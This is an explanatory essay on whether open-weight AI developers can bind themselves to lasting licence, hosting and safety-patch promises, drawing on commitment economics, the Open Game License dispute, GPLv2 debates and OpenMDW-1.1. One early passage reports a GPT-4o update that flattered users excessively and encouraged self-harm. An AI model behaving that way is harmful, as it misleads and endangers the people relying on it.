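# Whether open-weight model releases can bind developers to durable safety and access commitments

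## What developers can promise about a released model, and what makes a promise binding

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone may download and run under stated terms. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without asking the developer, the organisation that trained and released it. Companies, universities and hobbyists build on these models and come to rely on them. Developers have promised that a licence will last, that they will repair faults and that the next version will also be open, and they usually have the strongest reasons to make such promises on release day.

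The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) arranges the ways of sharing a model on a scale from closed to open. The public cannot use the most closed models at all. People can use the next group through an app, like the image generator Midjourney, or through an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another), like Anthropic's Claude 4. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are more open still, because anyone can download their weights. A few projects, such as BLOOM, also publish their training data and code. Most downloadable models come without the training code or data, and Meta attaches restrictions to Llama that open-source software does not normally carry, though people often call all downloadable models "open source". The missing data and code matter for repairs because outsiders cannot repeat the training that produced a fault without them.

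A downstream user is anyone who runs, hosts or builds on released weights. Many fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on their own examples, such as legal drafts or medical notes, and this changes the weights slightly to suit the job better. The result is a derived model. So is a merger of two models, or a compressed copy that stores each number less precisely to fit on cheaper hardware. People then derive further models from these. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe supply chains with many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, in which it is hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

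### Downloaded weights and hosted access

When a model stays on the developer's servers, every user gets whatever version the developer is running. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version without users having to do anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company had no way to recall. Websites that distribute models can remove a file, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who has a copy can keep using and sharing it.

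Downstream users also benefit from that permanence. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists stable access to the same version, with no outside dependency, among the benefits of running a model on one's own machines. It also gives figures for the cost of doing so. In early 2025, the largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At the original precision, the processors cost about $300,000. A hosting company charged $16 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from the same model, so $200,000 would have bought 12.5 billion tokens. Small users therefore have good reason to run open weights on a host's servers, even though the host can drop the model or raise the price. The open release gives them the option of moving to another host.

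### What a downstream user depends on

A company that builds a product on a downloaded model depends on four things. The first is the weights, both its own copy and a place where an auditor or a customer can fetch an identical one. The second is a supply of safety patches, which correct known safety faults after release by changing the weights, the filters around them or the model's standing instructions. The third is the usage terms, meaning the licence and any separate use policy. The fourth is the evaluation artifacts, meaning the test results, test sets, logs, code and reports that show how the developer examined the model.

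Evaluation artifacts, such as test sets and code, are easy to overlook. Casper and colleagues report that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The developer's results for the original model therefore do not apply to a derived model. Its maker has to run the tests again, which requires the test set and the code, not just a published score. Public records are often incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents that accompany a release, frequently omit how much training data the developer filtered out, which makes filtering methods hard to compare.

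The developer of an open-weight model can promise to make and publish safety patches, but whether those patches reach the copies and derived models already in use depends on other people. A company that hosts its own model can roll out a fix to everyone at once. Bengio and colleagues write that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Users can also switch off a filter that ships alongside the weights.

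### Restraint, hosting and future work

In a hypothetical case, a small developer releases a model and makes three promises on the download page: never to revoke the licence for this version, to keep the file at the same address for five years, and to fix serious safety faults for five years. Revocation means withdrawing permission already granted for a released version. In the third year, sales are disappointing and the developer lays off most of its engineers.

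A developer with one employee can keep a promise not to revoke a model's licence as easily as a developer with a thousand, because it only has to refrain from acting. Keeping the promise means giving up whatever the developer could have earned by changing its mind, but it doesn't require any spending. Whether a court would stop the developer from revoking the licence is a separate legal question with a long history.

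Storing and serving the file costs a little money. DeepSeek v3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, according to Solaiman and colleagues. If the developer stops hosting the file, anyone else with a copy can host it instead, provided the licence permits redistribution and users can check that the copy is identical to the original.

The promise to fix faults is the hardest to keep. If a user reports that a certain phrasing gets the model to encourage self-harm, someone must reproduce the fault, change the weights or a filter, check that the change has not damaged other abilities, and publish the result. If handling such reports takes two engineers at $250,000 a year each and $100,000 a year of computing, the developer has committed to spending $600,000 a year on an old model, whether or not that model still earns anything. Outsiders cannot easily take over the work if the training data and code are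 private.

A promise not to relicense later versions under different terms falls somewhere in between. It requires only restraint, but it covers versions that do not exist yet, so no user has a copy to fall back on.

### Credible commitment

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if, once breaking it becomes attractive, the promisor will still have reason to keep it or somebody will be able to enforce it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), the classic treatment, notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Nobody seems to want this right, but Schelling writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." Without it, a company could not borrow or sign a contract, because nobody could hold it to the agreement afterwards.

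An enforceable promise can still be easy to undo. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more, so the seller has to believe that $16,000 is the final offer. But the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Bets with many people would be much harder to cancel. A public licence resembles many bets because a developer can pay one customer to cancel a contract but cannot get everyone who has downloaded a file to give up their rights under the licence. However, each of those people may have too little at stake to sue.

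Reputation can partly replace a court in enforcing promises. Schelling says this requires that both the promise and the outcome be public, and that the future dealings a breach would destroy be worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. Promises of future work often fall short on the first condition, because a developer has to announce that it is revoking a licence but can abandon a model without saying anything. Schelling compares the case of a government that promises to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Nobody can measure compliance with that promise, so the remedy is to tie it to something visible, even if the line is arbitrary. Similarly, users can't check whether a developer takes safety seriously, but they can check whether it publishes either a fix or a written refusal within thirty days of a confirmed report. Schelling also recommends dividing a large promise into small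 consecutive ones, so that each side can test the other with little at stake. A quarterly patch report would serve that purpose.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to ordinary trade, where one side must spend money that is useful only if the other side stays. The fuller model that Williamson (1985) gave in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* goes as follows. A supplier builds equipment for a single buyer. The equipment costs k and has no other use, and the product then costs v to make. The buyer places an order, later learns what the product is worth to them (anything from 0 to 1, with equal likelihood) and may cancel. If cancelling is free, the supplier has to recover k from the orders that go through, so the break-even price p satisfies

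p = v + k / (1 − p).

With v = 0.3 and k = 0.1, chosen for easy arithmetic, the price is 0.5 and the buyer cancels half the time. In one case out of five, the buyer cancels even though the product is worth more than the 0.3 it costs to make, so a worthwhile trade is lost.

Now suppose the buyer gives the supplier a hostage, the literature's term for anything of value that a party forfeits by backing out. If the hostage is worth exactly k to both sides, the price falls to v + k, or 0.4, and the buyer cancels only when the product is worth less than 0.3. Giving the hostage raises the buyer's own average gain from 0.125 to 0.145, while the supplier breaks even either way. This result depends on the hostage matching the supplier's stranded investment, and a smaller hostage brings back part of the waste.

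With open weights, the stranded money is mostly the downstream user's, spent on fine-tuning, testing and integration, so the developer would need to put something at risk. Few developers do so formally, and Williamson gives some of the reasons. The holder of a bond may provoke a breach to collect it, and the other side cannot easily verify the size of the investment. Long contracts are also always incomplete, since nobody can list on release day the faults that users will find in a model three years later. Williamson cites a 32-year coal supply agreement in Nevada as a sensible response. The parties admitted that they had left things out and agreed to renegotiate any hardship within sixty days, then go to arbitration. A patch agreement could likewise fix a procedure without naming the faults.

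A commentary on Williamson's article objects that hostages prove nothing by themselves, because the holder will execute or return the hostage depending on which is then in the holder's interest. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that a penalty needs someone who gains by collecting it or whose job is to collect it.

### Second sourcing

A company can also reassure customers by giving up the power to exploit them. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied a monopolist whose customers must spend money to adopt its product. Once they have spent it, the monopolist can raise the price, and customers who foresee this hesitate to adopt. They show that if these set-up costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later, but if the costs are small, it can typically do just as well without a commitment.

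For years, chip makers licensed rivals to manufacture their designs, which gave customers a second source. According to Microprocessor Report (2009), government agencies and other important customers often insisted on one before they would sign. In 1986 Intel made itself the sole supplier of its 386 processor, ending its arrangements with AMD and others. Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) apply the term to software, treating a firm's decision to open its core technology to potential competitors as a form of second sourcing.

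Publishing weights under a licence that lets others host them appears to be a strong form of second-sourcing, but only for the model released. The developer cannot overcharge locked-in customers for a model that a dozen hosting companies also serve. It can still keep the next model closed, just as Intel's earlier licences did not oblige it to share the design of the 386. A host with only the weights is also a poorer second source than a chip factory with the full design, because it can supply the model but may be unable to repair it properly.

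### When a promise holds

These arguments fit into one rough condition. Let D be the damages a developer would pay if somebody sued and won, q the probability of that, R the business and reputation it would lose, and G what it would gain by breaking the promise, including any money saved. The promise holds when

qD + R > G.

In its third year, the invented developer still has two years of patches to deliver at $600,000 a year, so stopping now would save $1.2 million. If there is a 5% chance that a user sues and wins $2 million, the expected damages are $100,000. If angry customers would also take away $700,000 of business, the total expected loss is $800,000, and the developer stops. If it had also signed a contract to pay one large customer $1 million for abandoning the model, and that customer had an 80% chance of collecting, the expected loss would be $1.6 million and the patches would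 continue. But if the developer decided to leave the open-weight business altogether and no longer cared about those customers, the lost business (R) would count for nothing. The expected loss would fall to $900,000, and the developer would stop even with the contract.

The condition doesn't account for whether a developer is able to keep its promise. A bankrupt developer may want to keep patching but lack the money, and Schelling's contractor without assets also has nothing to lose in a lawsuit.

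Williamson's (2009) Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, lists the usual supports for a commitment as reputation, disclosure and auditing, private dispute settlement, and hostages. People have tried six means of binding the developers of released software and models. Licence text gives users a defence if the developer takes legal action against them, and sometimes a claim of their own. Copies held by others reduce what a developer gains by withdrawing a model, because it stays in circulation, but they don't guarantee future patches. An outside body, such as a foundation with its own rights over the project, has both a motive and the standing to act. If the developer breaches a contract, it may have to compensate the customers who signed it. A statute can impose duties the developer never chose and have a regulator enforce them, so no individual user has to show a loss. Reputation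 needs no formal agreement, and its force depends on how much future business the developer stands to lose.

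## The Open Game License: can a perpetual licence be revoked?

In January 2023, Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons, tried to end a free licence that other publishers had relied on since 2000. It gave up within weeks, and no court ruled on whether it had the right. Anyone who builds on a downloaded model faces the same question of whether the owner of a work can take back a permission it gave to everybody.

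The licence began as a business plan. TSR, the game's previous owner, was $30 million in debt and close to bankruptcy when Wizards bought it in the late 1990s, according to The Conversation's *Content creators and corporations clash in Dungeons and Dragons licensing fiasco*. Ryan Dancey, who managed the role-playing games, borrowed the idea of an open licence from open-source software. The plan was to let other companies publish adventures for the same rules without paying, so that more people would learn those rules and buy the core rulebook from Wizards.

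Section 4 of Wizards of the Coast's *Open Game License Version 1.0a* (2000) grants everyone a "perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use the open material, but the licence does not contain the word "irrevocable". The open material was mostly rules text that Wizards published as a System Reference Document (SRD). Under section 3, people accept the terms by using the material. In return, they agree not to use the company's characters, settings and names, and not to advertise compatibility with its trademarks. Section 13 ends the licence for a user who breaks the terms and does not correct the breach within 30 days of learning of it.

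Section 9 became the centre of the dispute. It lets Wizards of the Coast publish updated versions of the licence, and it lets users choose "any authorized version" for material released under any version. In its *FAQ* (2004), the company told publishers that they could keep using an earlier version if they disliked a change. It added that it had no reason to make an unpopular change, since "the community would just ignore the change anyway."

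### The 2023 draft and the retreat

The leaked draft of Wizards of the Coast's *Open Game License 1.1* (2023) described version 1.0a as "no longer an authorized license agreement." From 13 January 2023, anyone who wanted to sell new work based on the SRD would have had to accept the new commercial terms or negotiate a separate deal. Publishers earning more than $750,000 a year from such work would have paid 20 to 25% of revenue above that amount. Wizards could have changed or ended the new licence for any reason on thirty days' notice. But users would have given Wizards an "irrevocable" licence to their own creations, which shows that the drafters knew the term and used it where it benefited the company.

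More than 60,000 people signed an open letter against the draft, according to a note by Natalie Boyd. Morgan Lewis, in *Dungeons & Dragons*, describes mass cancellations of subscriptions to D&D Beyond, the company's online service. Fortune (2023) reported threats to boycott a Dungeons & Dragons film due in March. Paizo, the largest competitor, had published its first game under the old licence. Rachel Schaub, a lawyer, reports that Paizo announced on 12 January that it was prepared to go to court and would create its own irrevocable licence, which five other publishers had already agreed to support.

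On 13 January, in D&D Beyond's *An Update on the Open Game License (OGL)*, Wizards dropped the royalties and its claim to users' work, and promised that material already published under version 1.0a would stay under it. Kyle Brink, the game's executive producer, apologised five days later in *A Working Conversation About the Open Game License (OGL)*. Wizards still wanted to stop publishers from using version 1.0a for new work. D&D Beyond's *Starting the OGL 'Playtest'*, which introduced a draft version 1.2 on 19 January, said that Wizards wanted to act against hateful content and could not if publishers could choose version 1.0a instead.

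More than 15,000 people answered a survey on that draft, and 89% were dissatisfied with the plan to deauthorise the old licence. On 27 January Brink announced in *OGL 1.0a & Creative Commons* that version 1.0a would stay in place. Wizards also released all of SRD 5.1 under a licence written by Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes standard licences. Brink called this "a one-way door", because Wizards does not control the text of that licence and so cannot issue a new version that deauthorises the old one.

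Reputational pressure worked here because the breach was public, customers could cancel their monthly subscriptions the same day, and the company had a film to promote. People who build on a free model from a developer that earns its money elsewhere would depend more on their legal rights.

### Bare licence or contract

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe the owner's copyright. If the user gives nothing in return, US lawyers call it a bare licence.

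1. The owner of a copyright can withdraw a bare licence at any time.
2. Publishers paid Wizards nothing for version 1.0a, so it was a bare licence.
3. Nothing in the text gives up the power to withdraw it. "Perpetual" means only that the licence has no expiry date.
4. Wizards could therefore withdraw the licence by giving notice.

The EFF, a US digital-rights organisation, first read the licence as revocable even though it was "perpetual" (EFF 2023). It explained the word by comparing a licence to a spell that makes someone invisible for an hour. The hour is like the licence's term. The caster can still dismiss the spell early, just as a licensor can revoke a licence, and the spell also ends if the invisible person attacks, which corresponds to a breach of the licence's terms.

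On 11 January EFF changed its mind, after people drew attention to old statements in which Wizards had treated the licence as a contract. The argument against revocation then becomes:

1. Wizards offered the material on stated terms, and publishers accepted by using it.
2. Both sides gave something. Publishers gained the right to copy the rules text, and gave up things the law would otherwise have let them do, such as stating truthfully that a product was compatible with Dungeons & Dragons.
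3. Under the law of Washington State, where Wizards is based, and of other states, nobody can unilaterally withdraw an offer that the other side has accepted.
4. The contract provides for termination only after an uncorrected breach, so a publisher that obeys the terms keeps its rights.

The two arguments differ on whether publishers gave anything in exchange for the licence. Wizards would have struggled to deny that they did, since its own FAQ had explained the licence in terms of offer, acceptance and consideration (what each side gives). EFF doubted that someone who merely plays a game has agreed to anything, but a company that prints "published under OGL 1.0a" in its book has plainly agreed to the licence.

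The contract argument protects only people who accepted the licence before they heard of its withdrawal. EFF concluded that Wizards could still refuse the licence to newcomers. An established publisher could have kept using it, but a company founded a year after the withdrawal would have had no offer to accept. For a model, that would mean fewer lawful users over time, with no new hosts to replace those that close.

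Wizards' draft relied on section 9 and did not use the word "revoke". The company reasoned that users could choose only an authorised version and that it decided which versions were authorised. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, examined this move in *Can They Do That?*, on the blog Property, intangible. She wrote that similar clauses in software licences let users choose between the old terms and the new ones. She thought the word "authorized" was probably there to stop outsiders from writing a modified licence and applying it to the company's material. In her view, the move was contrary to the drafters' intent, but she did not rule out that it might work.

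The other evidence favours her reading. Dancey told EN World that the company would have written such a power into the licence if it had wanted one (*Ryan Dancey -- Hasbro Cannot Deauthorize OGL*). EFF added that courts interpret an ambiguous contract of this kind against the party that drafted it. Wizards had also told publishers for years that old versions would remain usable. A publisher would probably have won on this point, but would have had to fight a lawsuit against a subsidiary of the toy company Hasbro.

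### Consideration without money

Open licences rarely involve payment, so the contract argument works only if a court accepts something else as consideration. The best-known US decision is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that gave away DecoderPro, a program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Its licence let people modify and distribute the files provided that they kept the credits and marked their changes. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included parts of DecoderPro but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes.

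The trial court held that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. This mattered because courts in that part of the country presumed irreparable harm in copyright cases, which made it easier to get an order stopping the infringement. They made no such presumption in contract cases, and both sides admitted that damages might be impossible to calculate.

The appeal court disagreed. It distinguished a condition, which limits the permission itself, from a covenant, which is a separate promise. Someone who ignores a condition has no permission and infringes the copyright, but if they only break a covenant, the permission still stands and the owner can claim only for breach of contract. The court treated Jacobsen's terms as conditions because they used the words "provided that". The judges also wrote that the absence of money "should not be presumed to mean that there is no economic consideration".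 Giving software away could win its creators market share, a better reputation and free improvements from strangers.

AI developers get similar benefits from releasing weights, so the passage is useful to downstream users. But the court was not ruling on revocation. Jacobsen, the owner, wanted it to find consideration so that he could enforce his terms, whereas an owner trying to revoke a licence would argue that there was none. Chestek made this point in the Software Freedom Conservancy's *GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018), and knew of no other decision that had analysed the question in depth.

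### Reliance

A user who loses on consideration may still win through promissory estoppel, under which a court enforces a promise because somebody reasonably relied on it. The details differ between states, but Chestek lists four things a user generally has to show: the owner made a clear promise, the owner could reasonably expect people to act on it, the user did act on it, and the user would suffer a harm that only enforcing the promise can prevent.

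Suppose a company downloads a model under a perpetual licence and spends $300,000 on fine-tuning and testing it for use in hospitals. The licence contains the promise, and the developer published the weights so that people would build on them. If a court let the developer revoke the licence, the company would lose most of that money. A student who downloaded the same file and has done nothing with it would find it much harder to show a loss. Estoppel therefore protects each user according to what that user has spent. But a developer cannot know in advance how many users could rely on estoppel, which makes revocation a bad risk.

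### The argument over GPLv2

The same questions had divided programmers in 2018. The kernel of the Linux operating system uses version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires them to share modified versions on the same terms. The licence does not contain the word "irrevocable". When the Linux project adopted a code of conduct, some people suggested that contributors who objected might withdraw permission to use their code. In response, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, asked Chestek to write her analysis, as it explained in *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018).

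Chestek inferred a promise from several clauses of GPLv2. Anyone who modifies the program accepts all the licence's terms. Each later recipient automatically receives a licence from the original licensor. Under section 4, people who received copies or rights "from you" keep their licences as long as they comply, even if yours ends. A contributor has modified the program, so they have agreed to these terms and cannot revoke the licences of people downstream.

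A message on the kernel mailing list, *SFConservancy misleads in "update" explaining GPLv2* (2018), objected that "you" in the licence means the person receiving the software. On this reading, section 4 protects a user whose supplier has broken the terms, but does not limit the copyright owner. Chestek's answer works for kernel contributors, because they received the program before they changed it. It works less well for someone who wrote a program alone and never needed a licence to it. A developer that trains a model from scratch and releases it under GPLv2 would be in the same position.

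Eben Moglen, a Columbia University law professor who drafted the next version of the licence, took a stronger position on the list. GPLv2 states that it can end if its terms are violated. In *Re: The linux devs can rescind their license grant*, Moglen (2018) argued that US copyright law therefore recognises no other way of ending it. He called the matter "settled" and gave *Jacobsen* little weight, because the Federal Circuit had only been predicting how another court would read its own law.

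A pseudonymous poster, visionsofalice (2018), replied that this rule covers only licences that somebody bargained for, and that most people who use Linux have given nothing for it. In another message, visionsofalice cited the legal writers Lawrence Rosen and Raymond Nimmer as agreeing that the owner of a free licence may revoke it at will. Moglen denied this and promised a full article. In these exchanges, which were again about consideration, Moglen described the rule as statutory without naming a section of the statute, so the reader has to take much of this on his authority.

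### What the standard licences contain

Newer licences deal with the problem directly. The table compares the wording of the Open Game License with that of five common ones.

| Licence | Wording on duration or withdrawal | What ends a user's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Open Game License 1.0a | "Perpetual" | Breach not corrected within 30 days of becoming aware of it |
| MIT | Neither "perpetual" nor "irrevocable" | No termination clause, but users must keep the notice |
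| Apache 2.0 | "Perpetual" and "irrevocable" | Suing over patents in the work ends the patent licence |
| GPLv2 | Neither word, but recipients keep their rights while they comply | Breach, automatically |
| GPLv3 | "Irrevocable provided the stated conditions are met" | Breach, with ways to regain the licence |
| CC BY 4.0 | "Irrevocable" | Breach, but rights return if the user corrects it within 30 days of discovering it |

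The MIT licence is short and popular, and it leaves the question of revocation to general law. In *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"*, Mitchell reports that lawyers who have discussed it usually conclude that revoking an MIT grant would be hard or practically impossible. He argues that open licences nearly always operate as contracts, and that no owner could track down every copy in circulation. But he wonders whether a large company might send a competitor a revocation notice simply to delay it. Even a weak claim can scare away a small firm's customers before the dispute is resolved.

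Calling a licence "irrevocable" makes a notice revoking it less convincing, because the owner can no longer argue that the licence left the power to withdraw it intact. The word does not supply consideration, so an owner could still argue that the promise not to revoke was a gift, though users would then have an excellent case for reliance. A developer that means to keep its licence open loses nothing by adding the word, so users should ask why a licence omits it.

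### Limits on an irrevocable licence

An irrevocable licence still ends for a user who breaks its conditions, so it matters who decides whether a breach has occurred. In the abandoned draft of version 1.2, Wizards promised that content placed under the licence could never be withdrawn from it. But the draft also forbade "harmful" content and conduct, gave Wizards the sole right to decide what counted, and made users promise not to challenge the decision in court. Mitchell concluded in *Open Game License Version 1.2 Draft* that "hateful" would mean whatever Wizards chose. Wizards could therefore have ended the licence for any publisher it disliked, even though it could not have revoked it for everyone.

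Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 203*, individual authors can also end a copyright grant, including a non-exclusive licence, "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". They can do so during a five-year period that starts 35 years after making the grant, if they give between two and ten years' notice. Congress wanted to protect authors who sell their rights before anyone knows what the work is worth. *An Empirical Study of Case Law Relating to 17 U.S.C. § 203* (Yuvaraj, 2024) mentions disputes over copyright termination involving Paul McCartney, Duran Duran and the heirs of John Steinbeck.

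This is a remote concern for most models. The section excludes works made for hire, which include what employees create as part of their jobs, so it would rarely apply to a company's weights, even if copyright covers weights. It could apply to a model that one person trained at home. If that person released it in December 2026, the licence could end in December 2061 at the earliest. Anyone who had already made a derived model could keep using it under the old terms but could not make another. The author would also have to serve notice on the licence holders, and it is unclear how to do that when thousands of unknown people have downloaded the model.

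A recent decision may extend such terminations beyond the United States. In January 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *Vetter v. Resnik* that a songwriter who ended a 1963 grant had recovered the rights worldwide, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fifth Circuit Interprets Copyright Termination and Renewal Provisions to Apply Worldwide*. The case concerned the section on grants made before 1978, which has nearly the same language about foreign rights as section 203. SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on June 16, 2026* (2026) lists the music company BMG's petition for the Supreme Court to review the decision.

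Bankruptcy is a more immediate risk for a young AI company. The US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt firm, or the trustee running it, reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. Section 365(n) protects people who hold licences to the firm's copyrights, patents or trade secrets. They can keep the rights they had just before the bankruptcy, as long as they keep paying any royalties due, but they cannot make the firm carry out its other obligations. If a developer had promised a hospital both a licence and five years of security fixes, the hospital could keep using the model but would have to find somebody else to fix it. It would have a claim for the missing work, alongside the firm's other creditors. A trustee may be unable to reject a free public licence at all, because the user often has little left to perform.

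If the developer sells the copyright instead, section 205(e) of the Copyright Act generally protects a non-exclusive licence that a user took before the sale, provided the licence is in writing and signed by the owner. A text file in a public repository is in writing, but a hostile buyer could dispute whether anyone signed it. Someone who downloads the file after the sale is in a weaker position than an existing user, particularly if they know about the new owner. Keeping dated records of the download and the licence that came with it is an easy way for users to protect themselves.

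Other countries have different rules. Moglen explained that GPLv2 relied on US law to make it irrevocable, and that he wrote irrevocability into GPLv3 because the same rule was unreliable abroad. Civil-law countries such as Germany and France do not require consideration for a contract, which removes the main argument for revocation. However, section 42 of Germany's Copyright Act lets authors recall rights to a work that no longer reflects their convictions, if they compensate the user, and authors cannot waive this right in advance. English law does require consideration. Estoppel there normally serves only as a defence, which is what a user needs if the owner sues for infringement.

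### Permission without upkeep

An irrevocable licence gives people permission to use a work but leaves its owner free to abandon it. Mitchell points out that no common open licence contains a promise to keep working on the project. The owner can also release new work under different terms, as the companies behind Elasticsearch and Redis did. CC BY 4.0 expressly allows the owner to stop distributing the material, although people who already have it keep their rights. Wizards could remove SRD 5.1 from its website. Publishers would then have to rely on their own copies, and nobody could make the company correct an error in the rules.

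Errors in a model can be more serious than errors in game rules. Suppose a developer releases weights under Apache 2.0, and a clinic later finds that the model recommends dangerous doses of a common drug. The licence allows the clinic to retrain the model and share the result, but it doesn't require the developer to keep the download page up, respond to the clinic's report or release its test data.

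## OpenMDW-1.1: an open licence written for AI models

Developers now apply software licences such as Apache 2.0, MIT and the GPL to models, which consist mostly of things other than software. In 2025 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, published a licence for whole model releases, the Open Model, Data and Weights License Agreement (OpenMDW). Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped to write it. Version 1.1 came out on 28 May 2026, when the Linux Foundation also announced that Nvidia planned to use it for future releases in four of its model families.

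A software licence mainly grants permission under copyright, which clearly protects code that people write. A model release can also contain weights, training data, test sets and a model card. Copyright covers the wording of the model card, a patent might cover a training method, and European law has a separate right for some databases. The weights may fall under none of these. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) argues that Apache 2.0 leaves users unsure whether it licenses the weights and what they may do with a model's outputs.

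Developers can attach a different licence to each part of a model release. For example, LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation project, recommends Creative Commons licences for model cards and technical reports. But academic researchers found it complicated to work out which licence belonged to which part, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the message that submitted OpenMDW-1.1 for outside review. Michael Dolan is the Linux Foundation's senior vice-president for legal and strategic programmes.

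### What the licence grants

People accept OpenMDW-1.1 by exercising the rights it grants. The licence permits them, free of charge, "to deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under all the copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in those materials. "Model Materials" means one or more models, including their architecture and parameters, and any related data, documentation and software that the developer supplies under the agreement. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) lists evaluation data and scripts among the materials the licence can cover.

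The developer does not have to supply any of them. A release of just weights and a one-page model card complies with the licence. If the release includes a test set, a downstream user may run it on a derived model, change it and publish it. If the developer keeps the test set private, the licence gives nobody a right to see it.

OpenMDW-1.1's only condition is that anyone who distributes any part of the materials must include a copy of the agreement and the notices of copyright and origin that apply to that part. Unlike Apache 2.0, it does not require people to mark the files they have changed. Someone who downloads a derived model may therefore find no record of what its maker changed, which makes it harder to judge whether the original developer's safety tests still apply. The licence places no restrictions on outputs.

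Under OpenMDW-1.1, developers provide the materials "as is", without any warranty of accuracy or of freedom from defects, even defects nobody could have discovered. They accept no liability for claims arising from use of the model. The licence also makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials, obtaining any consents they need, and investigating what the materials contain.

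### What ends the grant

OpenMDW-1.1 does not contain the words "irrevocable" or "perpetual". Only its clause on lawsuits expressly ends a user's rights, but the whole grant is also "subject to your compliance with this agreement".

The arguments from the Open Game License dispute would give users a fairly good case against a developer that tried to withdraw the permission. The text describes the licence as an agreement, explains how people accept it and names one event that ends it, so a court could infer that the developer kept no general power to revoke. Users also give something in return, since they must keep the notices and will lose the licence if they sue over the materials. However, the text never rules out withdrawal. The drafters could have settled the question by adding the word "irrevocable", which appears in Apache 2.0, one of the two approved licences that Dolan named as most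 similar.

On 13 August 2026, Dolan submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that decides which licences meet its Open Source Definition. The OSI's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages on the review mailing list between that day and the end of the month, most of them about OpenMDW.

Pamela Chestek, the lawyer who had analysed the revocability of GPLv2, warned in *For Approval* (2026) that a court could read the paragraph on clearing rights as imposing a duty on users. If somebody sued a developer for contributing to a user's copyright infringement, the developer could try to limit its liability by telling the user that they had lost their licence because they had not cleared the rights in the training data. The user could not have cleared those rights, particularly if the developer never disclosed the data, but might still lose a business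 built on the model.

Dolan replied that the paragraph only allocates risk. It contains no words such as "you shall", and Apache 2.0 also makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate. On this reading, the licence's "one termination mechanism" is the lawsuit clause. Chestek cited a standard manual on contract drafting, which classifies "is responsible for" as language of obligation and advises against it because it is unclear. Dolan accepted that this was probably fair criticism of the drafting and offered to explain the intended meaning in the licence's FAQ.

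That explanation would help users in court, but Nvidia or another developer, not the Linux Foundation, licenses the models and could argue for a different reading. Sado (2026), in *For Approval*, suggested adding a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement independently requires users to obtain third-party permissions. This would work better for future releases because it would bind every developer that used the new text.

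### The lawsuit clause

A user loses all rights under OpenMDW-1.1 if they file, maintain or voluntarily join a lawsuit claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, whether the suit is against the developer or somebody else who uses the model. Suits that respond to a corresponding suit against the user are exempt. Version 1.0 covered only patent claims. The foundation added copyright after feedback from corporate legal teams, and Dolan describes this as the only substantive change.

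Other open licences have similar clauses for patents. Under Apache 2.0, someone who sues over patents in the work loses only their patent licence. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, pointed out in *For Approval* (2026) that a patent suit under the Mozilla Public License 2.0 ends the copyright licence too.

The argument centred on a case that Chestek proposed. A developer includes a small MIT-licensed program in its model release but breaks the program's licence, perhaps by removing the author's name. If the program's author sues over the copying, the author loses the right to use the model.

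Dolan confirmed that the clause would apply, but argued that the author would lose nothing they wanted. The author could send demands and negotiate without losing the licence, and could still sue for damages or a court order stopping distribution. They would only have to stop using a model they were calling unlawful, and they could choose from many others. Dolan, who worked at IBM during the SCO litigation, compared the clause with that dispute, in which SCO claimed rights in the Linux kernel while distributing the kernel and selling licences to it. Dolan thought an exception for good-faith suits would not work because every plaintiff claims to act in good faith.

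Chestek answered that a company can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists, whereas copyright infringement requires deliberate copying. The clause therefore makes an innocent author give something up to challenge what may be intentional wrongdoing. Chestek called this "antithetical to open source principles" and opposed version 1.1 because of it, but remained open to version 1.0 if the foundation fixed the paragraph on clearing rights.

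Dolan is right that the clause does not prevent anyone from suing, but the claim that it costs a genuine victim nothing is too strong. Suppose the author's company has spent $300,000 fine-tuning the model and building a product on it, and the copyright claim is worth $50,000. The company would be better off tolerating the infringement unless it moved to another model before suing. The clause also has no procedure for restoring the licence after a case ends, although Dolan described it as applying while the suit continues.

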